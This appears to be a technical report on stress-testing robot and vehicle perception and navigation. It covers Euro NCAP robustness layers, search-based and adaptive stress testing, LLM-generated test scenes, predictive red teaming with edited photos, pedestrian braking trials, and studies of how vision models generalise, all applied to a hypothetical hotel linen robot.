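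Each robustness layer changes one thing about a standard test. Some layers test the car's decisions, for example by having a pedestrian walk slightly faster than usual. The perception layers cover other types of road user, unusual clothing or colours, bad weather, darkness (1 lx), low sun, headlamp glare, clutter and partly hidden pedestrians.

Early trials on four cars showed why it is useful to vary the standard test. Palao and colleagues report that traffic cones along the car's path or a parked car sharply reduced braking performance in some cars that did well in the standard test. Changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position caused trouble more often than changes affecting perception, although the team considers it too early for firm conclusions.

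The pass criteria vary by condition. With clutter beside a stationary car, the result must be as good as in the standard test. The criterion for darkness is only that the result stay out of the lowest of five bands, which permits an impact at up to 30 km/h when a car approaches a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h. The levels seem to be agreed values rather than percentiles of measured conditions. Palao and colleagues list crash data, laboratory trials, published research and feasibility studies as the evidence behind the programme.

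For the linen robot's maker, the weakest part of the design is how Euro NCAP checks the perception layers. Manufacturers mostly demonstrate them with their own road data. Euro NCAP can ask for track tests of some layers, such as darkness and clutter, but not of low sun, weather or the target's appearance. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), the form for this evidence, lists the perception training dataset as a possible source. Good results on images used for training would be weak evidence of performance on new roads. All the layers account for only about 10% of the score, so a manufacturer could ignore them and still do well.

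In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues at Applus IDIADA, a Spanish testing company, measured how the layers affect the sensors themselves. They mounted one camera and one long-range radar on a saloon car and compared the positions the sensors reported for a dummy car with satellite positioning accurate to 2 cm. They also counted how often each sensor detected the dummy car at each distance.

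The camera clearly performed worse in darkness, detecting the target less often and measuring its distance and speed less accurately. Turning the target at an angle also reduced detection beyond 100 m and increased distance errors at shorter range. The radar, which sends out its own radio waves, was little affected by any layer. This is what one would expect from physics. The study tested only one sensor of each kind, so it can't show how much cameras differ from one another.

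The team couldn't test changes of appearance objectively. Sensors are trained to recognise real cars and pedestrians, but test tracks use dummies designed to be detected as the real thing. If a sensor misses a dummy in an unusual coat, it may also miss a real person in that coat, or the coat may only have made the dummy less like a person to the sensor. The linen robot's maker avoids this problem by testing with real obstacles, and needs dummies only for people.

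Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the car's control software, without better sensors. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because it left out weather, low sun and appearance, which the researchers themselves expect to significantly affect perception.

### Cubes on a railway track

The maker could also reduce the number of tests by dividing the ODD into small sections and testing each separately. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, call such a section a micro-ODD. They tried the method on simulated software for a locomotive that moves wagons around a freight yard in Munich. Their micro-ODD covered a single journey from one track to another, under a clear sky between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m.

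The tests used cubes as obstacles because a list of people, animals and lost cargo is never complete, while a cube can stand for anything of about its size. The cubes' edges ranged from 0.5 m, the size of the smallest object the locomotive must detect, to 3 m, roughly the size of a wagon. Each of eight arrangements of track and obstacle was run once with each of six cube sizes and once without a cube, making 56 runs. The locomotive had to stop safely for a cube on its own track and drive past one on a neighbouring track.

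The software detected the smaller cubes but became unreliable at about 2 m and missed the larger ones. With its default settings, it failed to group the laser scanner points on a large cube into an object. The tests also showed that the digital map was crude, which made the locomotive stop for cubes that were beside a curve and not in its way.

For a hotel, the sections might be a corridor, a lift lobby and a breakfast room. A windowless corridor needs no tests of low sun, which shortens the list of factors and removes many impossible combinations. But robots often have trouble where sections meet, such as at the doorway between a dark corridor and a bright lobby, so doorways need their own tests.

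Cubes are less likely to transfer to the linen robot's learned module. The locomotive's obstacle detection checks only whether something occupies the track, whatever it looks like. Cubes would therefore be a fair test of a depth camera or laser scanner on the robot, but for the learned module they have the same weakness as the grey test pieces for factory cameras.

The result also shows why the choice of levels matters. An engineer who assumed that small obstacles are the hardest to detect might have tested only cubes of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m. The software would have detected all of them, and the engineer would not have learned that it could miss an obstacle the size of a wagon.

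## Can automated search find cases that engineers miss?

An engineer who chooses every test in advance can miss failures between or beyond the levels tested. Automated search uses the result of each test to choose the next one. Engineers who have used it on robot navigation report that it finds failures their own tests missed. There is much less evidence that it works for vision modules.

Search-based testing runs as a loop in a simulator. Testers describe a scene by a list of numbers, u = (u₁, u₂, …, u_k), such as the gloss of the floor, the height of the sun and the position of a bag. The simulator runs the robot in that scene, and a program calculates a score F(u) for how close the run came to failure. The program then changes some of the numbers, runs the new scene and keeps the change if the robot came closer to failing. In symbols, the task is to

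minimise F(u) over all u in U

where U is the set of scenes the testers allow. For a moving robot, F can be the smallest distance to any obstacle during the run:

F(u) = min over t of d(t, u)

where d(t, u) is the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle at time t.

For the linen robot's vision module, F could be the average probability the module gives to "obstacle" across a bag's pixels. Suppose this is 0.93 in the starting scene. Putting the window behind the robot lowers it to 0.81, so the program keeps that change. A glossier floor raises it to 0.84, so the program restores the old floor. A darker bag lowers it to 0.62, and turning the bag slightly lowers it to 0.44, so the module now labels much of the bag "floor".

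These figures are invented, but they show why the score has to be gradual. If the program recorded only whether the module found the bag, every scene except the last would count equally as a pass, and the program would have no basis for choosing one change over another.

### Likely failures instead of extreme ones

A program that only minimises F will move towards the worst scene its limits allow, such as a black bag on a polished black floor with low sun ahead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that testers in many fields can almost always produce a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to react. Their method therefore searches for the most likely failure.

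In adaptive stress testing, the program controls disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of pedestrians. At each time step t it picks a disturbance xₜ, which has a probability p(xₜ | sₜ) given the current state sₜ of the simulation. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which covers the method's use for ships, gives an objective that amounts to this:

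maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), provided that the final state s_T is a failure

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the program can receive a small penalty for each likely disturbance and a large one for each unlikely one. It then uses reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error guided by rewards, to find the failure with the smallest total penalty. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator only has to return the likelihood of each disturbance and whether a failure has occurred, so testers don't need to know how the robot's software works.

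Adaptive stress testing defines what counts as a failure and then looks for the most likely condition that causes one, which comes close to a formal definition of a probable worst case. A maker would usually set a minimum likelihood instead and look for the hardest condition that is at least that likely.

Suppose the linen robot's module misses a bag in two kinds of scene. The first has a medallion carpet (5% of hotels), low sun (10% of working hours) and a bag that nearly matches the carpet (20% of bags). If these are independent, the probability of the scene is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001. The second has a polished black floor (1% of hotels), a smeared lens (5% of the time) and a black bag (20% of bags), so its probability is 0.0001, also assuming independence. The method returns the carpet scene because it is ten times as likely.

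The answer is only as accurate as those probabilities. If medallion carpets are in one hotel in 400, the carpet scene's probability falls to 0.00005 and the order reverses. The most likely single scene may also not belong to the most common kind of failure. Fifty slightly different scenes with a probability of 0.00008 each add up to 0.004, four times the carpet scene's original probability, though none of them would rank first.

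Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, and passed the most likely near-collisions to its developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the method found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline methods. The results are encouraging, but engineers have much better data on how aircraft move than on which bags guests leave on which carpets.

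A variant of the method by Lee and colleagues searches for scenes in which a new system fails but an older one doesn't. This would be useful to a manufacturer that has just retrained its vision module.

### Surrealist on drones and a legged robot

Testers without good probability estimates can keep a search realistic by starting from a real event. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes Surrealist, a tool that does this for drones. It takes the log of a real flight and adjusts the obstacles in a simulator until the simulated drone behaves much as the real one did. It then varies the obstacles to make the flight harder. The tool found critical failures in how drones running PX4, an open-source autopilot, avoid obstacles.

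*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) adapted Surrealist to ANYmal, a four-legged robot that the Swiss company ANYbotics sells for industrial inspection. This version started from five hand-made scenes instead of logs. In each, the robot had to walk 10 m past simple obstacles, such as two boxes 2 m apart or the walls of a corridor. The search moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to bring the robot as close to them as possible.

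The pilot study tested two experimental versions of the navigation software, here called A and B. A safety stop means that a separate safety layer halted the robot because it was about to hit something.

| Software | Search aimed at | Tests | Reached the goal | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 429 | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| B | A | 429 | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| B | B | 422 | 68.3% | 11.1% |

Version A had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 m. It either entered too close to an obstacle, which set off a safety stop, or avoided gaps that were wide enough and ran out of time looking for another route.

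The team compares A and B on tests that the search selected for A's weaknesses, which is unfair to A. Comparing each version on the tests selected for its own weaknesses is fairer, and B still does much better, with 68.3% against 40.3%.

The team also takes B's drop from 71.2% to 68.3% as a sign that the search adapts to each version's weaknesses, but each set has only a little over 400 tests, so chance could easily produce a drop that small. In one of the five kinds of scene, B did better on the tests aimed at it than on the other set (89.8% against 69.2%).

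ANYbotics then used the tool for six months on its current release and four candidates for the next one. It keeps those results confidential, so the public evidence is a survey of eight of its engineers, only three of whom had used the tool themselves. All eight rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures and chose regression testing (repeating old tests on new software) as a good use for it. Half found it about as fast as their earlier methods and valued it mainly for the automation.

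Surrealist had already produced every failure that one engineer had seen. However, field tests of the current release revealed two new types of failure, and the team then asked for searches aimed at them. This suggests that the search had missed them, though it reproduced failures well once engineers knew what to look for.

### Faulty robots and impossible scenes

A search can also lower its score by making the task impossible, such as by leaving a gap narrower than the robot. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) address this in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* with a tool called AIProbe. It spreads test scenes evenly over the range of each parameter and gives each scene to both the agent (the software under test) and a separate planner. AIProbe attributes the agent's failure to the agent if the planner completes the task safely,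 and to the scene if no safe plan exists.

Using a planner to check whether each scene is solvable can greatly change the test result. In one game, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. The planner showed that about 6,815 of 10,000 scenes were impossible, and the agent solved all the others. Without this check, testers would have counted the impossible scenes as failures by the agent. Agents that the team had deliberately given defects failed about 2,140 of the solvable scenes.

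In the game Flappy Bird, however, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 scenes. A plan proves that a scene is solvable, but a scene that timed out may or may not be. The planner also requires the same actions to always have the same result, so the team couldn't use it on a simulated walking robot whose physics varied slightly from run to run.

For a vision module, the matching question is whether the picture contains enough information to find the obstacle. The linen robot's maker could show the picture to people, or calculate whether the bag's edge stands out from the image noise. If people can't find the bag and its edge doesn't stand out, retraining the module won't help, and the robot needs another sensor, a lower speed or a narrower ODD.

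### Scenes written by language models

An automated search can vary only what testers have described with numbers. If they didn't include folded sheets, the search will never test a scene with one on the floor. Language models could suggest such objects, since their training text covers most everyday places, and several teams have used them to write whole scenes.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, tested a warehouse robot from PAL Robotics in simulation. They gave GPT-4.1 a labelled map, the robot's route and a requirement, such as keeping a safe distance from people and objects. GPT-4.1 then generated tasks for two simulated workers that might make the robot break the requirement. After each run, GPT-4.1 was given the results and revised the workers' paths.

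This feedback made the scenes much harder. On one of five routes, compared with scenes the model wrote without feedback, the robot's average distance to the nearest object fell from 1.95 to 0.39 m and collisions with people rose from 0.7 to 8.0. Travel time increased by only 2% to 7%.

The team also measured variety in 15 combinations of route and requirement. With feedback, the written scene descriptions were more varied in all 15, but the movements of the robot and workers were more varied in only seven. A maker that judged coverage from the descriptions would therefore overestimate it.

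*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) describes a scenario generator that runs on a laptop. One language model writes a scene, a different one criticises it, and the first revises it. A simulated robot then tries the scene 50 times. If the robot fails at least five times or collides often, the first model writes similar scenes. Otherwise, it has to write a scene that differs from its recent attempts.

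The robot had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order while avoiding obstacles. The team tested it in 512 scenes from the language models and 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed 82.0% and 79.6% of its runs in the two sets of random scenes. In the scenes from the language models, it completed fewer runs and collided more often.

Part of this difference may come from the number of tiles and obstacles, since more of either gives the robot more chances to fail. The language models usually generated scenes with the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random generators used anything from one to 20 tiles. The study did not include random scenes with the maximum of both, which would have been a fairer comparison. The language models also placed obstacles mostly along eight compass directions, so their scenes covered less of the room.

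Hodge and colleagues use the models' descriptions of the scenes to identify triggering conditions. These descriptions need careful interpretation because they state what a scene was meant to do rather than what caused the failure. For example, one model described a scene as blocking the most direct routes, but the robot completed all 50 runs there without a collision.

AIProbe's developers also tried using GPT-4o to generate scenes. In the lava game, the agent failed in 8,793 of GPT-4o's 10,000 scenes, compared with about 6,815 of AIProbe's. The same agent had solved every solvable scene in AIProbe's set, so most of the extra failures were probably in unsolvable scenes.

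None of these studies tested a camera-based vision module. The robots navigated with laser scanners, and the game agents received positions and distances directly. The linen robot's maker can therefore best use language models to suggest objects and situations for people who know hotels to check.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Engineers can use image-editing models to test vision without building a simulated hotel. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used one to predict which changes in lighting, background or objects would make a robot arm worse at picking things up from a table. Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses.

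The method starts with photographs from the robot's normal work. The image editor Imagen 3 follows a written instruction, such as to add a person close to the table, and produces four versions of each photograph. A second model compares the four with the instruction and picks the best or discards them all.

The team then measures how unfamiliar each edited picture is to the robot's control network. The network converts every picture into a list of numbers, and the method compares this list with those of the most similar training pictures. A picture counts as an anomaly if the distance is above a threshold. The prediction is simply

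predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited pictures that are anomalies

The team sets the threshold from the robot's success rate in normal conditions. If the robot succeeds 65% of the time, 35% of ordinary pictures count as anomalies.

The team checked the predictions in over 500 trials on real hardware, covering 12 changed conditions and two control networks. Predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one network and 19 for the other. Some effects would have been hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one network's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

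With an average error of 0.19, the predictions are too inaccurate for deciding whether a robot is good enough, since a predicted success rate of 70% could easily turn out to be 50% or 90%. They are more useful for choosing which conditions to try first. Some of the error may come from the hardware trials. If the team spread the trials evenly, each network had only about 20 per condition, and a success rate measured in 20 trials is typically off by about 0.1.

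The predictions also helped with training. The team collected new data in the three conditions with the worst predictions and retrained a network on it. Success rates rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and also rose in others.

The linen robot's maker could use the editing step without the anomaly detector. Majumdar and colleagues need the detector because a single picture can't show whether a robot arm will complete its task. But if an editor changes only the carpet, the bag stays where it was, so the original labels are still correct and the maker can count the module's errors directly.

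This would also be safer, because unfamiliar pictures are often not the dangerous ones. A medallion carpet may be very unfamiliar to the module and still cause no errors. The module may miss a white sheet on pale vinyl because it looks just like an empty floor, and the detector could rate that picture as normal for the same reason.

Majumdar and colleagues edited each camera's view separately, so their method wouldn't suit a stereo camera, which needs matching edits in both views.

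### What a simulated failure proves

When a search finds a failure, the maker knows that the software can fail in that scene in the simulator. Repeating the scene shows whether the software fails there regularly. Whether a real robot would fail in the same way depends on how accurate the simulator is.

The engineers at ANYbotics mostly trusted their simulator. Their main reservations were that it lacked sensor noise and moving obstacles, and that real obstacles are rarely neat boxes and cylinders. Khatiri and colleagues consider these gaps manageable for navigation, because the planner works from processed sensor data. They recommend simulation for finding flaws in planning, and physical tests for scenes where perception may get worse. A vision module, however, gets its images straight from the simulator, so any flaw in how it draws floors and light affects the module directly.

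Search makes flaws in the simulator a bigger problem because it moves towards anything that lowers the score, including flaws that a fixed set of tests would run into only by chance. Suppose the simulator draws a thin sheet and the floor beneath it at almost the same height, so that patches of floor flicker through the sheet. The search could return hundreds of cases in which the module misses the sheet because of this flicker, which doesn't happen with real linen.

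The maker can check the simulator's results by building some of the scenes in a hall, including scenes that the module passed. Suppose it builds 20 scenes that the module failed in simulation and 20 that it passed. If only 12 of the failures recur, the other eight wasted some time. If the module fails in three of the scenes it had passed, the result is more serious, because the simulator missed dangerous errors. For instance, a simulator that doesn't model how a dusty lens scatters light will never produce the failures that this scattering causes.

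Even when the search finds a real failure, that failure may be rare. The failure rate of about 60% for ANYmal's version A applies only to the hard scenes that the search collected.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because it may have stopped too early or a failure may involve something outside its parameters. Lee and colleagues note that such methods generally cannot prove that failures are absent. Mathematical verification can, but usually only for simplified models of a system.

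The score may also be normal in scenes close to a failure, in which case the search is no better than random sampling. If the module misses a sheet in one of every 10,000 scenes, 1,000 runs would then have only a 9.5% chance of finding a failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).

The maker can test its search by planting faults, much as AIProbe's developers gave their agents defects. It could train one version of the module without any pictures of white objects on pale floors, confirm in the hall that this version misses such objects, and run the search on it. If the search finds that weakness but finds nothing in the real module, the maker has some reason to think the real module lacks weaknesses of that kind, at least within the scenes the simulator can draw. If the search misses the planted weakness, a clean result on the real module is very little evidence that it is sound.

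## What does a pass say about conditions that were not tested?

Suppose the linen robot's vision module passes its whole stress suite. The maker will want to conclude that the module also copes with milder versions of the tested conditions, such as a satin floor if it passed on a polished one, and with other kinds of condition, such as a mirrored lift lobby. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, and the case for the milder versions is much stronger.

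### From the hardest level to milder ones

Let e(s) be the module's error rate when a condition has severity s. A pass at the hardest level covers the milder levels only if

e(s) ≤ e(t) whenever s is milder than t

The monotonicity premise is that error never falls as severity rises. If it holds, an error rate of 5% at the hardest level is an upper limit for all the other levels. When several factors vary together, the premise must also hold for any change that makes some factors harder and none milder.

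The table gives the share of bags that three invented modules find on five floors.

| Floor | Module A | Module B | Module C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, matt | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Plain, satin | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| Fine repeating pattern, matt | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Fine repeating pattern, satin | 97% | 79% | 80% |
| Large medallions, polished | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A maker that tests only the easiest and hardest floors gets the same results for all three modules, but the premise is true only of module A. Module B misses a fifth of the bags on plain satin floors, perhaps because nearly all its training floors were either matt or polished. Module C works on satin floors and on finely patterned floors, but not on floors that are both.

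The pairwise covering array of fifteen tests includes the fine pattern on satin in three scenes. Module C would pass all three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), so even a suite that covers the pair could easily miss the problem.

There is good reason to expect the premise to hold for some conditions. Software can add noise to a clean picture, so a detector that works on noisy pictures could also handle clean ones if the noise were added first. The best possible detector therefore never does worse on clean pictures than on noisy ones. The same reasoning applies to dimming at a fixed exposure, which software can imitate by discarding some of the electrons each pixel counted.

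A learned module isn't the best possible detector, and nobody adds the noise. A module trained only in dim corridors might do worse in bright ones. In the WildDash tests, a network scored slightly higher on badly blurred street images than on sharp ones. For noise and dimming, the premise is therefore only a starting assumption, though a reasonable one, and the maker can check it at a few middle levels.

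Other parts of the robot can also make the premise false. Suppose the robot has a lamp that switches on when the light falls below 50 lx. At 30 lx the lamp lights the floor well, but at 60 lx it is off and the camera's view is dim. A suite that tests 30 lx and 300 lx would miss the worst level, even if the module itself behaves regularly.

There is little reason to expect the premise to hold for texture and appearance. The argument about adding noise doesn't apply to them, because a medallion carpet is not a degraded copy of a plain one, nor is a black rucksack a degraded copy of a brown one. Even size can mislead. The freight-yard locomotive detected small cubes and missed large ones, although most people would have expected the small ones to be harder to detect.

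Testing more levels helps, but the number of tests grows quickly. To be sure of catching a dip 10 units wide on a gloss scale from 0 to 100, the maker needs levels no more than 10 units apart, which makes 11 levels. Two such scales together make 121 combinations. Light is easier to test than carpet, because one carpet can't be changed gradually into another. The maker can dim a lamp slowly from 300 to 30 lx while the camera films, and get hundreds of light levels from one recording.

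### Reflective strips and automatic braking

The best public data on the premise come from cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars, tested whether clothing that helps drivers notice pedestrians at night also helps automatic braking (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*).

Testers drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing. All three cars detect pedestrians with cameras, and two also use radar. The dummy crossed from the near side in some runs and the far side in others. The crossing was either unlit, lit to 10 lx, or lit to 20 lx, the level American federal guidance recommends.

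The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help people quickly recognise a moving person, and many road workers wear something similar. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average percentage by which each car cut its speed before reaching the dummy. These are the figures for the Honda and the Mazda with dipped headlights. An average below 100% means the car hit the dummy at least once.

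| Car | Street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lx | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lx | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lx | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lx | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

An engineer who ranked these clothes by how well people see them would call black the hardest case. At 20 lx, the Mazda slowed by 84% for the dummy in black, which means it hit the dummy at about 6 km/h, but it hit the dummy wearing strips at full speed. Neither car slowed for the strips in any light.

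Even for the Mazda alone, lighting also changed whether black or white clothes were harder. White did slightly better than black in the dark (38% against 30%) but much worse at 20 lx (32% against 84%). The strips were the hardest clothes in any light. A maker that compared only black and white in the dark would have wrongly picked black as the harder of the two for a lit crossing.

The Honda slowed by 95% for white clothes at 10 lx but only by 62% at 20 lx, so more light seems to have made it perform worse. This evidence is weaker because each figure averages at most six runs. The team made up to three from each side and stopped early when the result seemed clear. Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests, and they write that they found no evidence that extra lighting degraded performance. The zeros for the strips are much harder to attribute to chance because they come from about a dozen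 runs per car.

The Subaru stopped in time in 52 of its 53 runs. The one collision happened in the tests with the strips at 10 lx, where the car's average was 82%, compared with 100% in the dark and at 20 lx. One collision can't show that 10 lx is worse than the other levels, even though the averages look like a dip at a middle level.

It was probably a serious collision, though. IIHS states that the car slowed by more than 80% even in that run, but Kidd and Spivey give the Subaru's average over all 53 runs as 98%, and a single run at 82% would have left the average above 99%. The 82% is most likely the average of all the runs with the strips at 10 lx. If the team made five such runs, which fits the total of 53, the car slowed by about 10% in the one it failed.

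The Honda and the Mazda violate the monotonicity premise, but neither avoided the dummy in black on an unlit road, so there was no pass there from which to infer other results. The Subaru did avoid it, and passed nearly every other test. This is some evidence, though from only one car, that a system that passes the hardest test by a wide margin is more likely to pass milder ones. A narrow pass gives much less assurance.

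Strips could fairly be called a different condition from black clothing rather than a milder level of it. Severity has to mean difficulty for the module, and the maker doesn't know how the levels rank until it has tested them. If it ranks them by how hard they are for people, it may think it is moving from a hard level to a milder one when it is moving to a different kind of condition.

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, covers newer cars and full road-worker clothing, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. Kidd and Spivey had suggested that reflective strips on black clothing might break up the human outline and that brighter clothing underneath might prevent this. AAA made five runs per condition, also at 40 km/h.

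| Car | Night, standard clothes | Night, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 avoided | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At night the Accord braked in three of the five runs with standard clothes and in none with high-visibility clothes. If the clothes made no difference, all three runs with braking would be ones with standard clothes about 8% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. It matches the CR-V's results with the strips and the jacket. By day the Accord avoided the dummy in all ten runs, whatever the dummy wore, so testing the clothes only by day would have shown no problem.

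Neither study examined the cars' internal workings, so the fault could be in how the camera's software classifies shapes, in how the car combines camera and radar data, or in the rules for when to brake. The linen robot's maker can at least tell these kinds of fault apart, because it can test its vision module without the planner.

### The floor scrubber at new sites

A pass on patterned carpet might also be evidence about how the module will perform in glare, or in a new building where pattern, light and furniture all differ a little from those in the test suite. No premise as simple as monotonicity supports this inference, so the maker has to rely on how other modules have performed.

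The closest case to the linen robot is the floor-scrubber project, whose dirt detector did well on a published dataset but failed on supermarket and airport floors. Much like the linen robot's developers, the team didn't expect any data from real sites until late in the project, so it had chosen a method that needs no training.

Some of the drop may come from the scoring. The score compares the area the detector marked with the area people outlined, and at the new sites people drew tight polygons instead of rectangles. A detector that marks the full square around a round stain scores 100% against a rectangle but only 79% against the stain's outline. The team also tested the detector without the filter that normally removes false detections as the robot moves. But the detector also marked tile joints and shadows as dirt, which no scoring rule explains.

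*Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* also reports that a classifier trained to recognise people in laser scans had an extremely limited ability to generalise to new places. The team trained it on 968 examples of people and 968 of other things from a university atrium, then tested it in an airport, a warehouse and a supermarket. Both the backgrounds and the people were different there. The classifier relied heavily on how strongly a person reflects the laser, which the warehouse staff's work clothes changed.

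A much cruder rule transferred better. It accepted any cluster of laser points 0.2 to 1 m wide and deep and 0.5 to 2 m tall as a possible person. It found 88% of the people in the university and 84 to 92% at the three new sites. It also made about two false detections for each real person in the supermarket, but it was about as bad in the university. People are roughly the same size everywhere, while their clothes and surroundings vary. A maker that knows which feature a component relies on therefore has some grounds for predicting whether it will transfer, but for most learned modules nobody knows which feature that is.

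### Do edited pictures predict new photographs?

Larger studies of transfer have looked at image classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph. Most use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The main results date from 2020 and 2021, and the networks they tested are old by current standards.

The obvious difficulty is that a better network usually does better on everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as

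ρ = a₂ − β(a₁)

where a₁ is a network's accuracy on the ordinary test, a₂ is its accuracy on the changed test, and β(a₁) is what networks with that ordinary accuracy usually score on the changed test. A network with ρ above zero has something beyond general quality.

The team tested 204 networks. Some tests used edited pictures, with added noise, blur or imitation fog, and others used new, unedited photographs. One set of new photographs, ImageNetV2, was collected by following the original test set's procedure as closely as possible.

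Networks that were unusually good on edited pictures had only a weak tendency to be unusually good on the new photographs. The correlation was 0.24, which means that robustness to one explains about 6% of the variation in robustness to the other. For pictures altered on purpose to fool the network, the correlation was −0.05. Training on much more varied data was the main thing that helped, but at best it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

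This is strong evidence against using an average score on edited pictures to judge readiness for new buildings. It is weaker evidence against edits in general, because some edits, such as changes in brightness, predicted performance on the new photographs better than others. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of edits also predict better than others, and proposes ways to choose them. But Taori and colleagues also found that training on brightness changes or blur didn't make networks substantially more robust to new datasets, so an edit that predicts well isn't necessarily worth training on.

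The study also has little bearing on physical mock-ups. A mock-up in a hall, with a real floor, lamps and lens, probably has more in common with a hotel than a photograph with added noise does.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict more?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a much more encouraging pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained over 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on changed images against its accuracy on ordinary test images. After they rescaled both axes, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2, and for 97.5% on a task that changed the lighting and textures of computer-drawn household objects.

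Their theoretical model gives the line a simple form:

Φ⁻¹(a′) ≈ c × Φ⁻¹(a)

Here a is the ordinary accuracy, a′ is the accuracy after the change, c is a constant that depends on the change, and Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into standard deviations of a normal distribution. If c is 0.7, a model's accuracy drops from 95% to about 87.5%, or from 99% to about 95%. Improving the module's accuracy in familiar buildings would then also improve its accuracy in the new building.

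The maker needs to know c to forecast accuracy from the line. If c is 0.5 in the new hotel, the model with 95% accuracy drops to about 80%. Miller and colleagues found their lines by testing many models on the changed images, but the linen robot's maker has no images from the hotel. The maker can therefore use the line to help choose between two modules, but not to predict how well either will work there.

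The pattern also has exceptions, and some of them closely resemble new venues. In one task, models had to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that had contributed no training images. Hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at the new hospital.

Another task was identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras at new locations, where the angle, light and background all changed. This task is perhaps the closest to a new hotel. The line accounted for 88% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among models trained from scratch.

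Noise was also an exception. The line explained 44% of the variation with plain random noise, against 93% with noise whose statistics matched those of the images. Sensor noise is one of the safest cases for inferring a pass in mild conditions from a pass in hard ones, but a module's accuracy on ordinary images may be a poor predictor of how much noise it can tolerate.

Accuracy under changed conditions can even fall as accuracy under ordinary conditions rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the data are noisy and the inputs contain many features irrelevant to the task. The depth model Depth Anything V2 may be an example. It had a lower average error than its predecessor but did worse on painted illusions.

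The theory predicts the straight line when the change in conditions is unrelated to the particular models being tested. Hotels meet this condition fairly well, since nobody furnishes them with the models in mind. But the relation can break down if someone who knows the models picks the change to hurt them. A stress suite built by searching for scenes where one module fails is such a change, so its scores may not predict performance in hotels even when ordinary test scores do.

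### Equal on the ordinary test, different under stress

Suppose the linen robot's maker trains the same network twice on the same images, and the two copies score equally well on held-back images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that such copies can still behave quite differently in new conditions.

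Their explanation is underspecification. Training selects only for good results on images like the training images, and many different settings of the network's parameters achieve this. With some settings, the network may detect a bag by its shape, and with others by its shadow. Which settings training produces depends on chance details, such as the random numbers used to start it.

The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in those random numbers. It also retrained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

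| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Coarse pixels | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
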